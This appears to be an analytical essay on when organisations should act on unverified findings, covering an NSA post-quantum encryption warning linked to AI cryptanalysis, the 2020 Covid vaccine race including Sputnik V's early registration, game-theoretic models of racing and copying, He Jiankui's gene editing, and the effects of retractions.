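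The government had decided to replace this encryption long before the December warning. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the change. Under the accompanying instructions, federal agencies must switch the most important covered systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030 for setting up keys and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. Most of the rest should follow by 2035.

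The Paypers (2026) reported that the joint statement set no new deadlines. Britain kept its dates of 2031 and 2035, which Whitehouse called "sufficient" even though he considered the discovery valid. If the discoveries turn out to be wrong, organisations that followed the advice will have done necessary work early.

Early work still costs money. Jean-François Bobier of Boston Consulting Group put the whole transition at 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years, according to The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'*. For a hypothetical organisation with an IT budget of $100 million and a transition bill of $4 million, paying three years early would cost about $0.5 million at 5% interest. If haste added another $1 million, acting on a false alarm would cost about $1.5 million.

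Suppose moving early would save the organisation $50 million if the warning is true. It should then move early, without waiting for proof, if the warning has more than a 3% chance of being true, because 3% of $50 million is $1.5 million, the cost of moving early.

These numbers are reversed when a finding promises a benefit instead of warning of a danger, because the large loss then comes from relying on a false claim, not from waiting. Suppose an AI system designs a new encryption method that it claims is cheaper and just as secure. Adopting the method without a proper check would save the same organisation $1.5 million, but a hidden flaw would cost it $50 million. The organisation should skip the check only if it is more than 97% sure that the method is sound.

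The NSA could therefore reasonably act on evidence that would never justify building a weapon. We can infer little from this about how it would treat an AI system's promise of a better radar or a new explosive. Teller's claims about the X-ray laser were mostly promises, and the laser would have protected nobody unless it worked.

However, officials can use a warning about a rival's weapons to justify promises about their own. The Department of Energy argued for research on the X-ray laser partly by pointing to possible Soviet progress. A state that hears a rival is close to a new weapon can strengthen its defences cheaply, but rushing its own untested weapon into service could cost far more. It needs strong evidence that the weapon works before doing that, however frightening the warning.

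The encryption upgrade also carries some risk. The NSA wants organisations to rely on standards that use structured lattices, and Anthropic says its papers slightly lower its long-term confidence in those standards. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2035, organisations that use it alone will have to replace their encryption again. The review group suggested combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break more than one. It also advised building systems that let engineers quickly swap one method for another. These systems cost more at first but make it cheaper to respond to each later warning.

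### The calls for calm

Security experts mostly agreed with the advice but objected to the panic. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan," said Zygmunt Lozinski, an IBM expert, at a conference in Amsterdam. When a speaker there asked whose organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, nobody raised a hand.

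Some of these experts sell help with the upgrade, so they benefit when customers worry. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said that "this kind of statement from the NSA is not business as usual".

Bitcoin fell more than 15%, to $51,000, by the morning after the warning, according to The Block's *'No need to panic'* (2026). Bitcoin relies on encryption that a quantum computer could break, but nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack. Shaun Maguire of the investment firm Sequoia Capital supported responsible disclosure but criticised "vague posting that creates mass hysteria". Justin Sun, who founded the cryptocurrency Tron, wanted researchers to say which algorithms were affected and how long users had to upgrade.

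Anthropic had faced a similar complaint from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had read its work in advance. He asked why the company had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people that cryptocurrencies were safe, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic could have said days earlier that its results did not affect RSA or Bitcoin, without giving attackers anything useful.

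The agencies had a harder choice, since naming an algorithm could show attackers where to look. But people who sold bitcoin in a hurry lost money because the warning was vague, while the agencies lost almost nothing. The $1.5 million estimate for a false alarm leaves out those losses and the risk that people will ignore later warnings if this one comes to nothing.

### The reported request to pause research

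On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. According to Faisal's summary, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. Which encryption was affected was still secret.

A pause would also be a response to a warning, but it would have much greater drawbacks than an early upgrade. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try, because nothing else would make cryptography more trustworthy. A short pause could give organisations time to repair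 a known weakness, but during a long one the companies might miss flaws in the new standards that a foreign laboratory would find and keep secret.

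## The race for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020

In 2020, an army, several governments and a group of drug companies had to decide whether to use a Covid-19 vaccine before a large trial had shown that it worked. AI-generated findings now present much the same choice between acting on an early result and waiting for a slow check, though AI did not produce the vaccine findings. These actors all faced this choice within a few months of each other, so they are easier to compare than actors working on different problems. The vaccine that drew the most criticism has since gone through a large trial.

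Phase 1 and 2 trials can show whether people tolerate a vaccine and produce antibodies, but only a large phase 3 trial can show whether it prevents disease.

| Date in 2020 | Actor | Decision | Human evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | China's military | Let its personnel use CanSino's vaccine for one year | Phases 1 and 2 |
| 22 July | China's government | Began giving trial vaccines to key workers | Phases 1 and 2, with phase 3 approved abroad |
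| 11 August | Russia's health ministry | Registered Sputnik V | Two trials with 76 people in total |
| 8 September | Nine drug companies | Promised not to apply before a successful phase 3 trial | No finished phase 3 trial |
| 6 October | FDA | Asked for phase 3 data with two months of follow-up | No finished phase 3 trial |

The order does not match the size of each country's outbreak. Chinese officials were trying to prevent the virus from returning, whereas the United States was in the middle of its epidemic and still waited.

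### China's army and key workers

CanSino, a Chinese company, developed its vaccine with an institute of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences (CNN, 2020). The phase 2 researchers learned on 11 June which volunteers had received the vaccine, according to Global Times' *COVID-19 vaccine receives special military drug approval in China*, and the army approved it two weeks later. The army acted before the phase 3 trial began, since on 11 July a co-founder of CanSino was still looking for countries to host the 40,000-person trial (GEN's *Candidate*).

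China's military could approve CanSino's vaccine for its own troops because it has its own authority over drugs. Its health bureau issued the approval, and CanSino needed the bureau's permission for any wider use. The military had helped to develop the vaccine, approved it and supplied the people who would receive it, so nobody outside had to agree. If the vaccine had harmed soldiers, the military would have had a large say in what the public learned. Its reason for hurrying is less clear, since China insisted that the pandemic had not affected its troops.

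The civilian program followed a law that allows the use of trial vaccines in a severe health emergency. According to China's National Health Commission (2020), the government approved the plan on 24 June and authorized use on 22 July for people at high risk, such as medical and customs workers. The government told the public a month later. Barrett noted that the commission had not said which vaccine these workers received (*China has been vaccinating key workers with unapproved COVID-19 vaccines for weeks*, 2020). By November, one manufacturer said it had vaccinated about a million people (Fortune, *A Chinese vaccine maker says it's inoculated 1 million people*, 2020).

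Chinese officials argued that the recipients had volunteered and understood the risks. A nurse on a Covid ward also stood to gain more from an early dose than most people. But the trials that would measure the risks had not finished, so the volunteers could not weigh them.

### Russia's registration of Sputnik V

The state-run Gamaleya institute in Moscow developed Sputnik V and tested it in two small trials. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2020), who ran the trials, report in *The Lancet* that each had 38 healthy adults and no placebo group. Only 20 people in each trial received both doses. One trial took place at a branch of a Defence Ministry hospital, and some of its volunteers were soldiers. That trial ended on 10 August, according to its registry entry, *An Open Study of the Safety, Tolerability and Immunogenicity*. Russia registered the vaccine the next day, more than three weeks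 before the institute published any results.

No volunteer had a serious reaction, but a trial of 76 people would miss most uncommon dangers. Suppose a vaccine seriously harms one person in 1,000, or about 10,000 people in a country that vaccinates 10 million. The chance that at least one of 76 recipients is harmed is 1 − 0.999⁷⁶, or about 7%. With 3,000 recipients it is 95%. This probability is roughly the q in the rule for skipping a check, although researchers would also need a placebo group to tell whether the vaccine had caused the harm.

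Russia registered the vaccine provisionally under an April 2020 decree, which let officials vaccinate risk groups under close monitoring but still required a large trial. The regulator approved that trial on 26 August. Medical staff would be vaccinated first, and the initial supply would cover only 10 to 15 of Russia's 85 regions, according to SHINE's *Russia first to approve vaccine for coronavirus*. The registration was therefore narrower than the announcement suggested, but it still let people receive the vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked.

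Russia would lose the value of being first if it waited. Tétrault-Farber and Soldatkin (2020) reported in *Putin hails new Sputnik moment* that President Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V himself and said that one of his daughters had received the vaccine. Its name recalled the first satellite. Russia hoped to restore some of the Soviet Union's scientific prestige and to sell the vaccine abroad, according to a press report reproduced in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Sputnik V* (2020). The claim to be first was doubtful because China had already registered a vaccine for limited use, as Vlassov (2021) points out in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*.

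Few people in Russia could insist on waiting for the final trial. A state institute had made the vaccine, and the health ministry paid for the early trials and registered it. A trade association of international drug makers asked the ministry to delay registration until the final trial had succeeded, but it had no power to enforce this. An official who agreed with the association would have had to contradict the president.

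### Why nine companies promised to wait

Four weeks later, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a public pledge to apply for approval or emergency use only after a phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy (Pfizer, *COVID-19 vaccine maker pledge*).

DCAT's *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* describes two of the nine companies, Moderna and Novavax, as clinical-stage, meaning they were still testing their products rather than selling them. The argument about judgment-proof firms implies that such companies should have been the most willing to skip the trial. But they could not sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission, and an application without phase 3 data would probably have failed, so skipping the trial would have saved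 them nothing.

The companies therefore gave up little by making the pledge, as long as the FDA kept to its standard. The pledge would have mattered if politicians had forced the agency to lower that standard, because the companies had promised not to take advantage. Global News' *9 drugmaker executives testing coronavirus vaccines pledge safety, high standards* (2020) reported worries that President Trump would pressure the FDA. The companies also wanted to reassure a public that distrusted both the agency and the administration, according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*.

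Signing together also made waiting safer for each company, because another signatory was less likely to apply first with weaker data and take the market. But the pledge set no penalty for breaking it and did not say how long a company had to monitor its volunteers.

### The FDA's two months

The FDA answered that question on 6 October. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for these data before the agency would allow emergency use:

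- efficacy of at least 50%, with a confidence interval entirely above 30%
- at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants
- safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, for at least a month after the last dose
- enough severe Covid cases, usually five or more in the placebo group, to tell whether the vaccine made the disease worse

The guidance was formally non-binding. But the FDA decided on the applications, so a company that ignored it could expect a refusal.

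The two-month follow-up period made it unlikely that the FDA could clear a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. The Trump administration held up the guidance for weeks, according to BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020), although two officials denied that anyone had blocked it. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020) describes how the FDA appeared to get around the White House by putting the main points into briefing papers for its outside advisers. The full guidance came out hours later.

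Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects with a plausible link to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. The antibodies that appear soon after vaccination peak within about four weeks, so protection that depended on them might start to fade in the second month. Krause and Gruber also warned that a shorter period could destroy an authorization's scientific credibility and make the public lose confidence in vaccines in general. These harms make L, in the rule for skipping a check, larger for a regulator than for a company that sells one vaccine.

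The FDA had relaxed its standard too. For a full licence, it generally asks for at least six months of safety follow-up. A draft from the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for three months of efficacy data even for emergency use, and some of the FDA's advisers doubted that two months was enough, according to slides from the FDA (2020). But the agency explained publicly what it would give up and why. The difference from Russia was still large. In the trials behind Sputnik V's registration, the 40 people who received both doses had about three weeks of follow-up after the second dose.

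### Whether others copied Russia

Russia itself repeated the shortcut. Vlassov reports that it registered two more vaccines, CoviVac and EpiVacCorona, after limited trials.

Other countries bought Sputnik V, but not always without phase 3 results. Regulators in Argentina and Pakistan said a confidential January 2021 report was crucial to their decisions, according to The Moscow Times' *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data*. That report contained interim phase 3 results, which Russia did not have in August 2020. The developers later said that 51 countries had registered the vaccine. Many buyers may have just wanted a vaccine they could get, so the number is weak evidence of whether they approved of Russia's timing.

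China acted before Russia, so it cannot have copied Russia. But on 22 August, eleven days after Russia registered its vaccine, China announced that it would offer trial vaccines to more groups. The official in charge said this would help cities to function if the virus returned in autumn or winter, and did not mention Russia.

Western companies and the FDA became more explicit about their standards after Russia's move, but the record does not show that Russia was the reason. Neither the companies' pledge nor Mezher's account of the dispute over the FDA's guidance mentions Sputnik V. The pressure at issue in both came from Washington. Russia's head start did not make the companies and the FDA drop phase 3, even though the American president wanted a vaccine quickly.

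Russia's developers sped up their announcements. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech reported that their vaccine was 90% effective, based on 94 cases of Covid. Two days later the developers of Sputnik V claimed 92%, based on 20. Vlassov notes that the trial's public registry entry had not specified such an early analysis.

The trial gave the vaccine to about three people for every one given the placebo, so 92% efficacy implies roughly 4 cases among the vaccinated and 16 in the placebo group. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for efficacy is about 74% to 98%. Twenty cases were enough to suggest a good vaccine, provided the developers had counted them correctly.

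### The 92% result and the doubts about its data

The interim results appeared in *The Lancet* on 2 February 2021, less than six months after registration. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2021) reported an efficacy of 91.6%. The review *COVID-19 Vaccines* gives a confidence interval of 85.6% to 95.2%. The calculation compares how often people in the two groups fell ill, using counts that appear in *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*:

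| | Vaccine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 14,964 | 4,902 |
| Covid cases from day 21 | 16 | 62 |
| Share who fell ill | 0.11% | 1.26% |

The vaccinated group's case rate was about one-twelfth of the placebo group's, so the vaccine seems to have prevented about eleven cases in twelve. None of the serious adverse events appeared to come from the vaccine.

Other scientists could not check the underlying data. In *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V phase 3 trial*, Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) objected that Sputnik V's developers would share the data only after the trial ended, and only with approval from several parties, including a "security department". The developers had never answered requests for the raw data from the two earlier trials. They had also changed the large trial's main measure after it began, from cases after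 the first dose to cases after the second, without publishing a reason. In one table, the age groups added up to 338 people, but the stated total was 342.

The strangest numbers were the efficacy figures for the five age groups, which all lay between 90.0% and 92.7%. Only 16 vaccinated people became cases, an average of about three per group. If a group had 3 cases among vaccinated people and 12 in the placebo group, the efficacy would be about 92%. One more vaccinated case would lower it to 89%, and two fewer would raise it to 97%, so chance should have spread the five figures further apart. Chemistry World reported that Kyle Sheldrick of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues calculated that fewer than one trial in 1,000 would produce such uniform results. Bucci and colleagues applied 18 other tests of the same kind to the paper and found no other major abnormality.

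The leaked report also gave two figures for the number of people in the trial on 24 November, 21,977 and 22,022, a difference of 45. One of the scientists who reviewed it for The Moscow Times said that infections among those 45 could have changed the efficacy significantly. If the rest of the data are genuine, the worst case is that all 45 received the vaccine and then caught Covid, which would have lowered efficacy to about 68%, still above the FDA's minimum. The three critics quoted by the newspaper had also signed the letter by Bucci and colleagues, so the newspaper's review is not independent of the letter.

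The developers replied that their reporting met regulatory standards. None of the discrepancies shows that Sputnik V failed, and the vaccine probably did protect people. But that does not prove Russia was right to register it in August, when officials had antibody measurements from a few dozen young adults and could not have known what the large trial would find.

### Trust at home and approval abroad

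Vlassov wrote in May 2021 that 70% to 80% of Russians in some groups did not plan to get a Covid vaccine or were unsure. When The Moscow Times published the leaked report later that year, people in Russia had received almost 75 million doses of Sputnik V, enough to give two doses to about a quarter of the population. Early registration may have made people more suspicious, but Vlassov gives no figures from before August 2020, and Russians could have had many other reasons to distrust a vaccine.

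Even a small loss of trust can outweigh the benefit of starting early. If early approval protects one million people three months sooner in a country of 100 million adults, the gain is three million person-months of protection. The country loses the same amount if distrust then keeps 250,000 adults, or 0.25% of the adult population, from being protected for a year. It would take a larger drop in uptake to cancel the gain if the first doses went to people at much higher risk than average.

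Foreign regulators also wanted more evidence. The developers announced that they had applied to the European Medicines Agency, but the agency said it had received no application. It later began a review and reportedly found "major" shortcomings in the data. Neither the agency nor the WHO had yet authorized Sputnik V when the leaked report appeared. If Russia had hoped that registering first would open those markets quickly, it had lost more than a year.

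### How far the comparison holds for AI-generated findings

A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, but a company can publish a proof or name a new drug target without anyone's consent. The FDA still requires human trials of AI-designed medicines, though it is newly open to AI models of toxicity. The restraint of the nine vaccine makers is therefore a better guide to how companies will treat those medicines than to how an AI laboratory will treat mathematics. It also suggests that small companies can be as patient as large ones when they cannot sell an unchecked product.

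Critics also knew which check Russia had postponed. Phase 3 is a standard step with a public start and end, so they could object on the day of the announcement. By contrast, there is no agreed final test for an AI system's explanation of what causes a disease, and a company that ran half as many confirming experiments as its rivals might never have to admit it.

The large trial went ahead anyway, with about 22,000 volunteers, and produced an answer within months. Such an effort was possible for a few vaccines during an emergency, but nobody could organise one for each of several hundred AI-generated findings, so many errors among them could stay hidden for much longer.

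Delay was unusually harmful in 2020 because people were dying while the vaccine trials ran. The FDA and the companies still waited for phase 3 results. Few AI-generated findings are as urgent, so their decision makes it more likely that a strong regulator would insist on checking such findings too.

The order of the actors is weaker evidence. Only one army moved early, and it answered to the same leadership as the government that followed it a month later. In both China and Russia, critics also had little power to delay a decision, so we cannot separate the effect of being an army or a state from the effect of that kind of government. University laboratories do not appear in the sequence as separate actors. Oxford's researchers, for example, developed their vaccine with AstraZeneca, which signed the pledge.

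## Whether one prominent defector is followed or discredits the practice

When a well-known company or laboratory starts using AI-generated findings without checking them, its rivals can copy it, or they can keep checking and hope to win its customers when a finding turns out to be wrong. Theories of racing predict copying, because careful rivals fall behind. A theory about used cars predicts that the defector will damage trust in everyone's findings, including those of rivals who still check.

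### Why skipping checks could spread

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

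Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, itself included, and that all are equally careful. If one of them lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

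s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk. Teams can reach these levels of risk without planning to, as each trims its precautions slightly in response to the others' trimming.

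More competitors usually means less safety in this model, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

If "safety" means verification, the model predicts that each laboratory that checks less will push the others to do the same. However, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model gives every team the same payoff after a disaster. A false finding mostly harms the people who use it and the company that sold it, and a careful rival may even benefit. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a more similar race, in which careful teams pay an extra cost and develop more slowly, but only careless teams run the risk.

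Who suffers the loss matters a great deal. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Being careful does little to protect a player if a rival can cause the disaster anyway. A company has a better reason to slow down if it can avoid a scandal by checking its own findings.

The first defector may also overestimate its advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a racer's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. A company that expects to gain six months by dropping a check gains little if its rivals drop theirs a week later.

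### How a single follower can decide the outcome

The race model treats the teams as alike except in capability. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, instead assumes that people differ in how many others must act before they will. He calls this number, or share of the group, a person's threshold. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one participant.

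If r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

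The same could happen with 100 laboratories. If one stopped checking and nobody followed, observers might conclude that the field had firm standards, even though one more defector would have brought in nearly everyone. A larger field is more likely to include a laboratory that will start without encouragement, and less likely to have a gap between thresholds where the copying stops, although adding laboratories doesn't lower anyone's threshold. The basic model counts every defector equally, but in practice a famous one might influence its rivals as much as several obscure ones would, so the copying might continue past such a gap.

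Outcomes in real groups may depend less on exact thresholds than they do in Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can reduce this dependence. For example, a laboratory that skips a check on a whim could become the missing second defector.

In the simple version of Granovetter's model, nobody who joins ever drops out. But scientific communities can shun a defector and governments can jail one, which may keep others from following.

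### How one defector could damage trust in everyone

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on sale has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

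In a hypothetical market, ten companies each sell one AI-generated drug target. A checked target is worth $10 million to a buyer, an unchecked one is worth $4 million on average, and checking costs $3 million. Buyers cannot tell checked targets from unchecked ones, so they pay the average value. If all ten companies check, each keeps $7 million. A company that stops checking saves $3 million and lowers the price by only $0.6 million. Every other company has the same incentive, and once all ten have stopped, each earns $4 million.

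Akerlof's argument therefore does not imply that lost trust will bring checking back. In this example, the drop in trust and the copying happen together. A careful company can avoid this outcome only if it can prove that it checks. If proof cost another $1 million, the company could sell at $10 million and keep $6 million, so it would rather check and prove it than sell unchecked targets for $4 million.

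Akerlof lists several institutions that help buyers judge quality. A guarantee makes the seller bear the loss, a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the company by buying less, and a licence certifies a minimum level of competence. FDA approval works somewhat like a licence. Lean gives buyers of proofs better protection than any of these. A guarantee may offer little protection for a claim about what causes a disease, since the company that gave it could go bankrupt before anyone learns whether the claim is true.

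### A small game of following or holding firm

The following game uses invented figures to illustrate how these arguments combine. A company sees a prominent rival skip a check and decides whether to do the same. Let x be the chance of exposure within the time that the company's managers care about. If the company skips the check, it gains g when there is no exposure and loses h when there is. If it keeps the check, exposure brings it r, the customers who leave the companies that skipped the check, and otherwise it gains nothing.

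Following is worth (1 − x)·g − x·h on average, and holding firm is worth x·r. The company should follow if

x < g/(g + h + r)

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. A negative r means that exposure hurts even a company that kept checking.

| What happens on exposure | g | h | r | Company follows if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers do not reward careful companies | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
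| Customers switch to careful companies | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10% |
| Customers partly blame careful companies too | 10 | 40 | −20 | 33% |
| Careful companies lose as much as careless ones | 10 | 40 | −40 | 100% |
| Many companies share the blame | 10 | 15 | 0 | 40% |

In the third row, customers cannot tell who checked, as in Akerlof's market, so a careful company has less to gain by continuing to check. If it could prove that it checked, it would move to the second row and be much less willing to follow the defector. The fourth row reproduces the result about shared catastrophes. The company bears the loss whatever it does, so h cancels out of the decision and even an enormous loss would not deter it from following. In the last row, each company that follows makes the next one more willing to follow, as in Granovetter's crowd.

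In the game, companies copy a defector when errors surface late. Suppose outsiders have an 8% chance each year of discovering that the unchecked findings are wrong. A founder who plans to sell the company in two years faces a 15% chance of exposure, while managers who expect to stay for five years face a 34% chance. With the payoffs in the first row, the founder stops checking too and the managers keep checking. A long wait, like the one before anyone publicly doubted Theranos, also gives more companies time to join and share the blame.

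Secrecy has a similar effect. If it cuts the yearly chance of discovery to 2%, the chance over five years is only about 10%, and the patient managers also follow.

Among other simplifications, the game assumes that companies can estimate x and that one exposure discredits everyone who skipped the check, although a follower's own finding might be sound. It still fits the two best-documented cases fairly well. In mathematics, errors in OpenAI's October release surfaced within a day, careful rivals could prove their results with Lean, and no rival has made a comparable release. In the vaccine race, critics knew from the first day which trial Russia had not finished, and Western companies did not follow, though the FDA would probably have refused them anyway.

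### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used a tool called CRISPR to create the first babies with edited genes. He had worked with couples in which the father had HIV, and said he had tried to make the children resistant to the virus. AI played no part, but he had acted on an unverified claim by applying it to people. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the technology was too new for anyone to know whether it was safe. It could have caused dangerous mutations that the children would pass on to their descendants.

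Scientists around the world condemned him. China prosecuted him and two collaborators, and he spent three years in prison. Nobody had to show that the babies were ill, because skipping the check was the offence. Anyone who announced another such birth could expect the same treatment, which deters imitators more than the punishment in the game does, since a defector there suffers only if its finding turns out to be wrong.

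For years, no one appeared to follow him. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who used to edit embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of a push towards the clinic. Then several companies appeared in 2025. The Chinese news site ifeng.com, relaying a Financial Times report of October 2026, described what had become of them:

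| Company | Status |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 after failing to raise more money |
| Manhattan Genomics | Closed by March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
| Preventive | Raised almost $30 million in 2025, partly from OpenAI's Sam Altman |
| Origin Genomics | Founded in March 2026 by Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan |
| Nucleus Genomics | Screens embryos and funds academic research on editing |

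These companies share He's goal of changing inherited genes, but none has announced a pregnancy. Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and tests editors designed with the help of AI on other kinds of cells. Tie told NPR that this was "the very first step". According to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, has said that the company does not currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a clinical trial. If the companies keep to this, they will do the checks that He skipped.

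The law may explain their patience better than He Jiankui's disgrace does. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and Congress has long barred the FDA from considering such experiments. Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Embryo editing was also taboo long before 2018, so we cannot tell how many scientists would have tried it without He's announcement.

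The temptation to follow him is growing. Undark reports an estimate by Harrington that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapy after birth routinely costs millions. Newer editing methods are also more accurate, although most scientists still think it is too early to use them to produce babies. Lower cost and greater accuracy raise g in the game.

Companies could lower h and x by moving abroad. Preventive has reportedly considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism". He Jiankui revealed his own experiment, but a clinic that sold edited embryos to private clients in a country with weak laws would not need to tell anyone, and its clients might prefer silence. Such clinics would be missing from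 the public record, so the absence of known followers is mainly evidence about people who would have wanted credit.

He Jiankui's experiment did not discredit gene editing as a whole. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, and doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby with a CRISPR therapy made specially for him. These treatments change cells that patients do not pass on to their children. Regulators and doctors could easily distinguish them from He's experiment, so the companies developing them did not have to share his disgrace.

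Embryo-editing companies cannot easily distance themselves from one another. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that Origin is rushing and could make a mistake that would set back the whole field. If he is right, that mistake would also hurt the more careful companies.

### How retractions affect neighbouring research

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, measured this kind of damage across biomedicine. They started with 1,104 papers published by 2007 and retracted by 2009. For each, they used PubMed's search tool to find earlier papers on closely related topics, excluding any that shared an author with the retracted paper. They compared citations to about 60,000 related papers with citations to 110,000 papers printed next to them in the same journal issues. A general rise or fall in a journal's citations would affect both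 groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

| Papers | Change in yearly citations after the retraction |
|---|---|
| Retracted papers | −69% |
| All related papers | −5.7% |
| Related papers, if the retracted results were still valid | no clear change |
| Related papers, if the results were doubtful | −8.7% |
| Related papers, if the results were invalid | −6.2% |
| – because of deliberate deception | −7.8% |
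| – because of honest error | no decline on average |

A loss of 5.7% is small for any one paper, but it grew over the years with no sign of recovery. An average field lost about 75 citations after a retraction for invalid results, roughly as if one of its most-cited papers had never existed. The loss was 14.4% in fields where a large share of the papers were recent, compared with 3.4% in others. Research that relies on AI is growing quickly, so it may be similarly vulnerable.

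Scientists might avoid a field after a retraction because it now seems less promising, or because they fear for their own reputations. Azoulay and colleagues found evidence of the second motive by comparing citations by company and university scientists. University scientists reduced their citations to related papers, while company scientists, who presumably care more about whether a result leads to a product, hardly did. The difference between responses to fraud and to honest error also suggests that scientists fear for their reputations, although those who hear of one fraud may also reasonably suspect others nearby.

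The worst cases do far more damage than the average one. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Science* retracted the paper within a year, and investigators later found fraud. The South Korean government cut its investment in stem-cell research for five years, and some researchers abroad left the field. In 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims had been useful.

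A defector's prominence matters mainly when the defector has been dishonest. In a study of retractions, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that scientists cut their citations to eminent colleagues more sharply than to others after fraud or misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. An earlier version of the study, also led by Azoulay, found that citations to an author's other, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average.

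If scientists treat unchecked AI-generated findings in the same way, a company's honest error will do little harm to its careful rivals and give them little reason to police the company. A company can strengthen its claim to honesty by labelling a finding as unverified, as OpenAI did in October. But the honest errors in the study included accidents such as contaminated samples, and scientists might be less forgiving of a company that knew of an easy check and chose not to run it.

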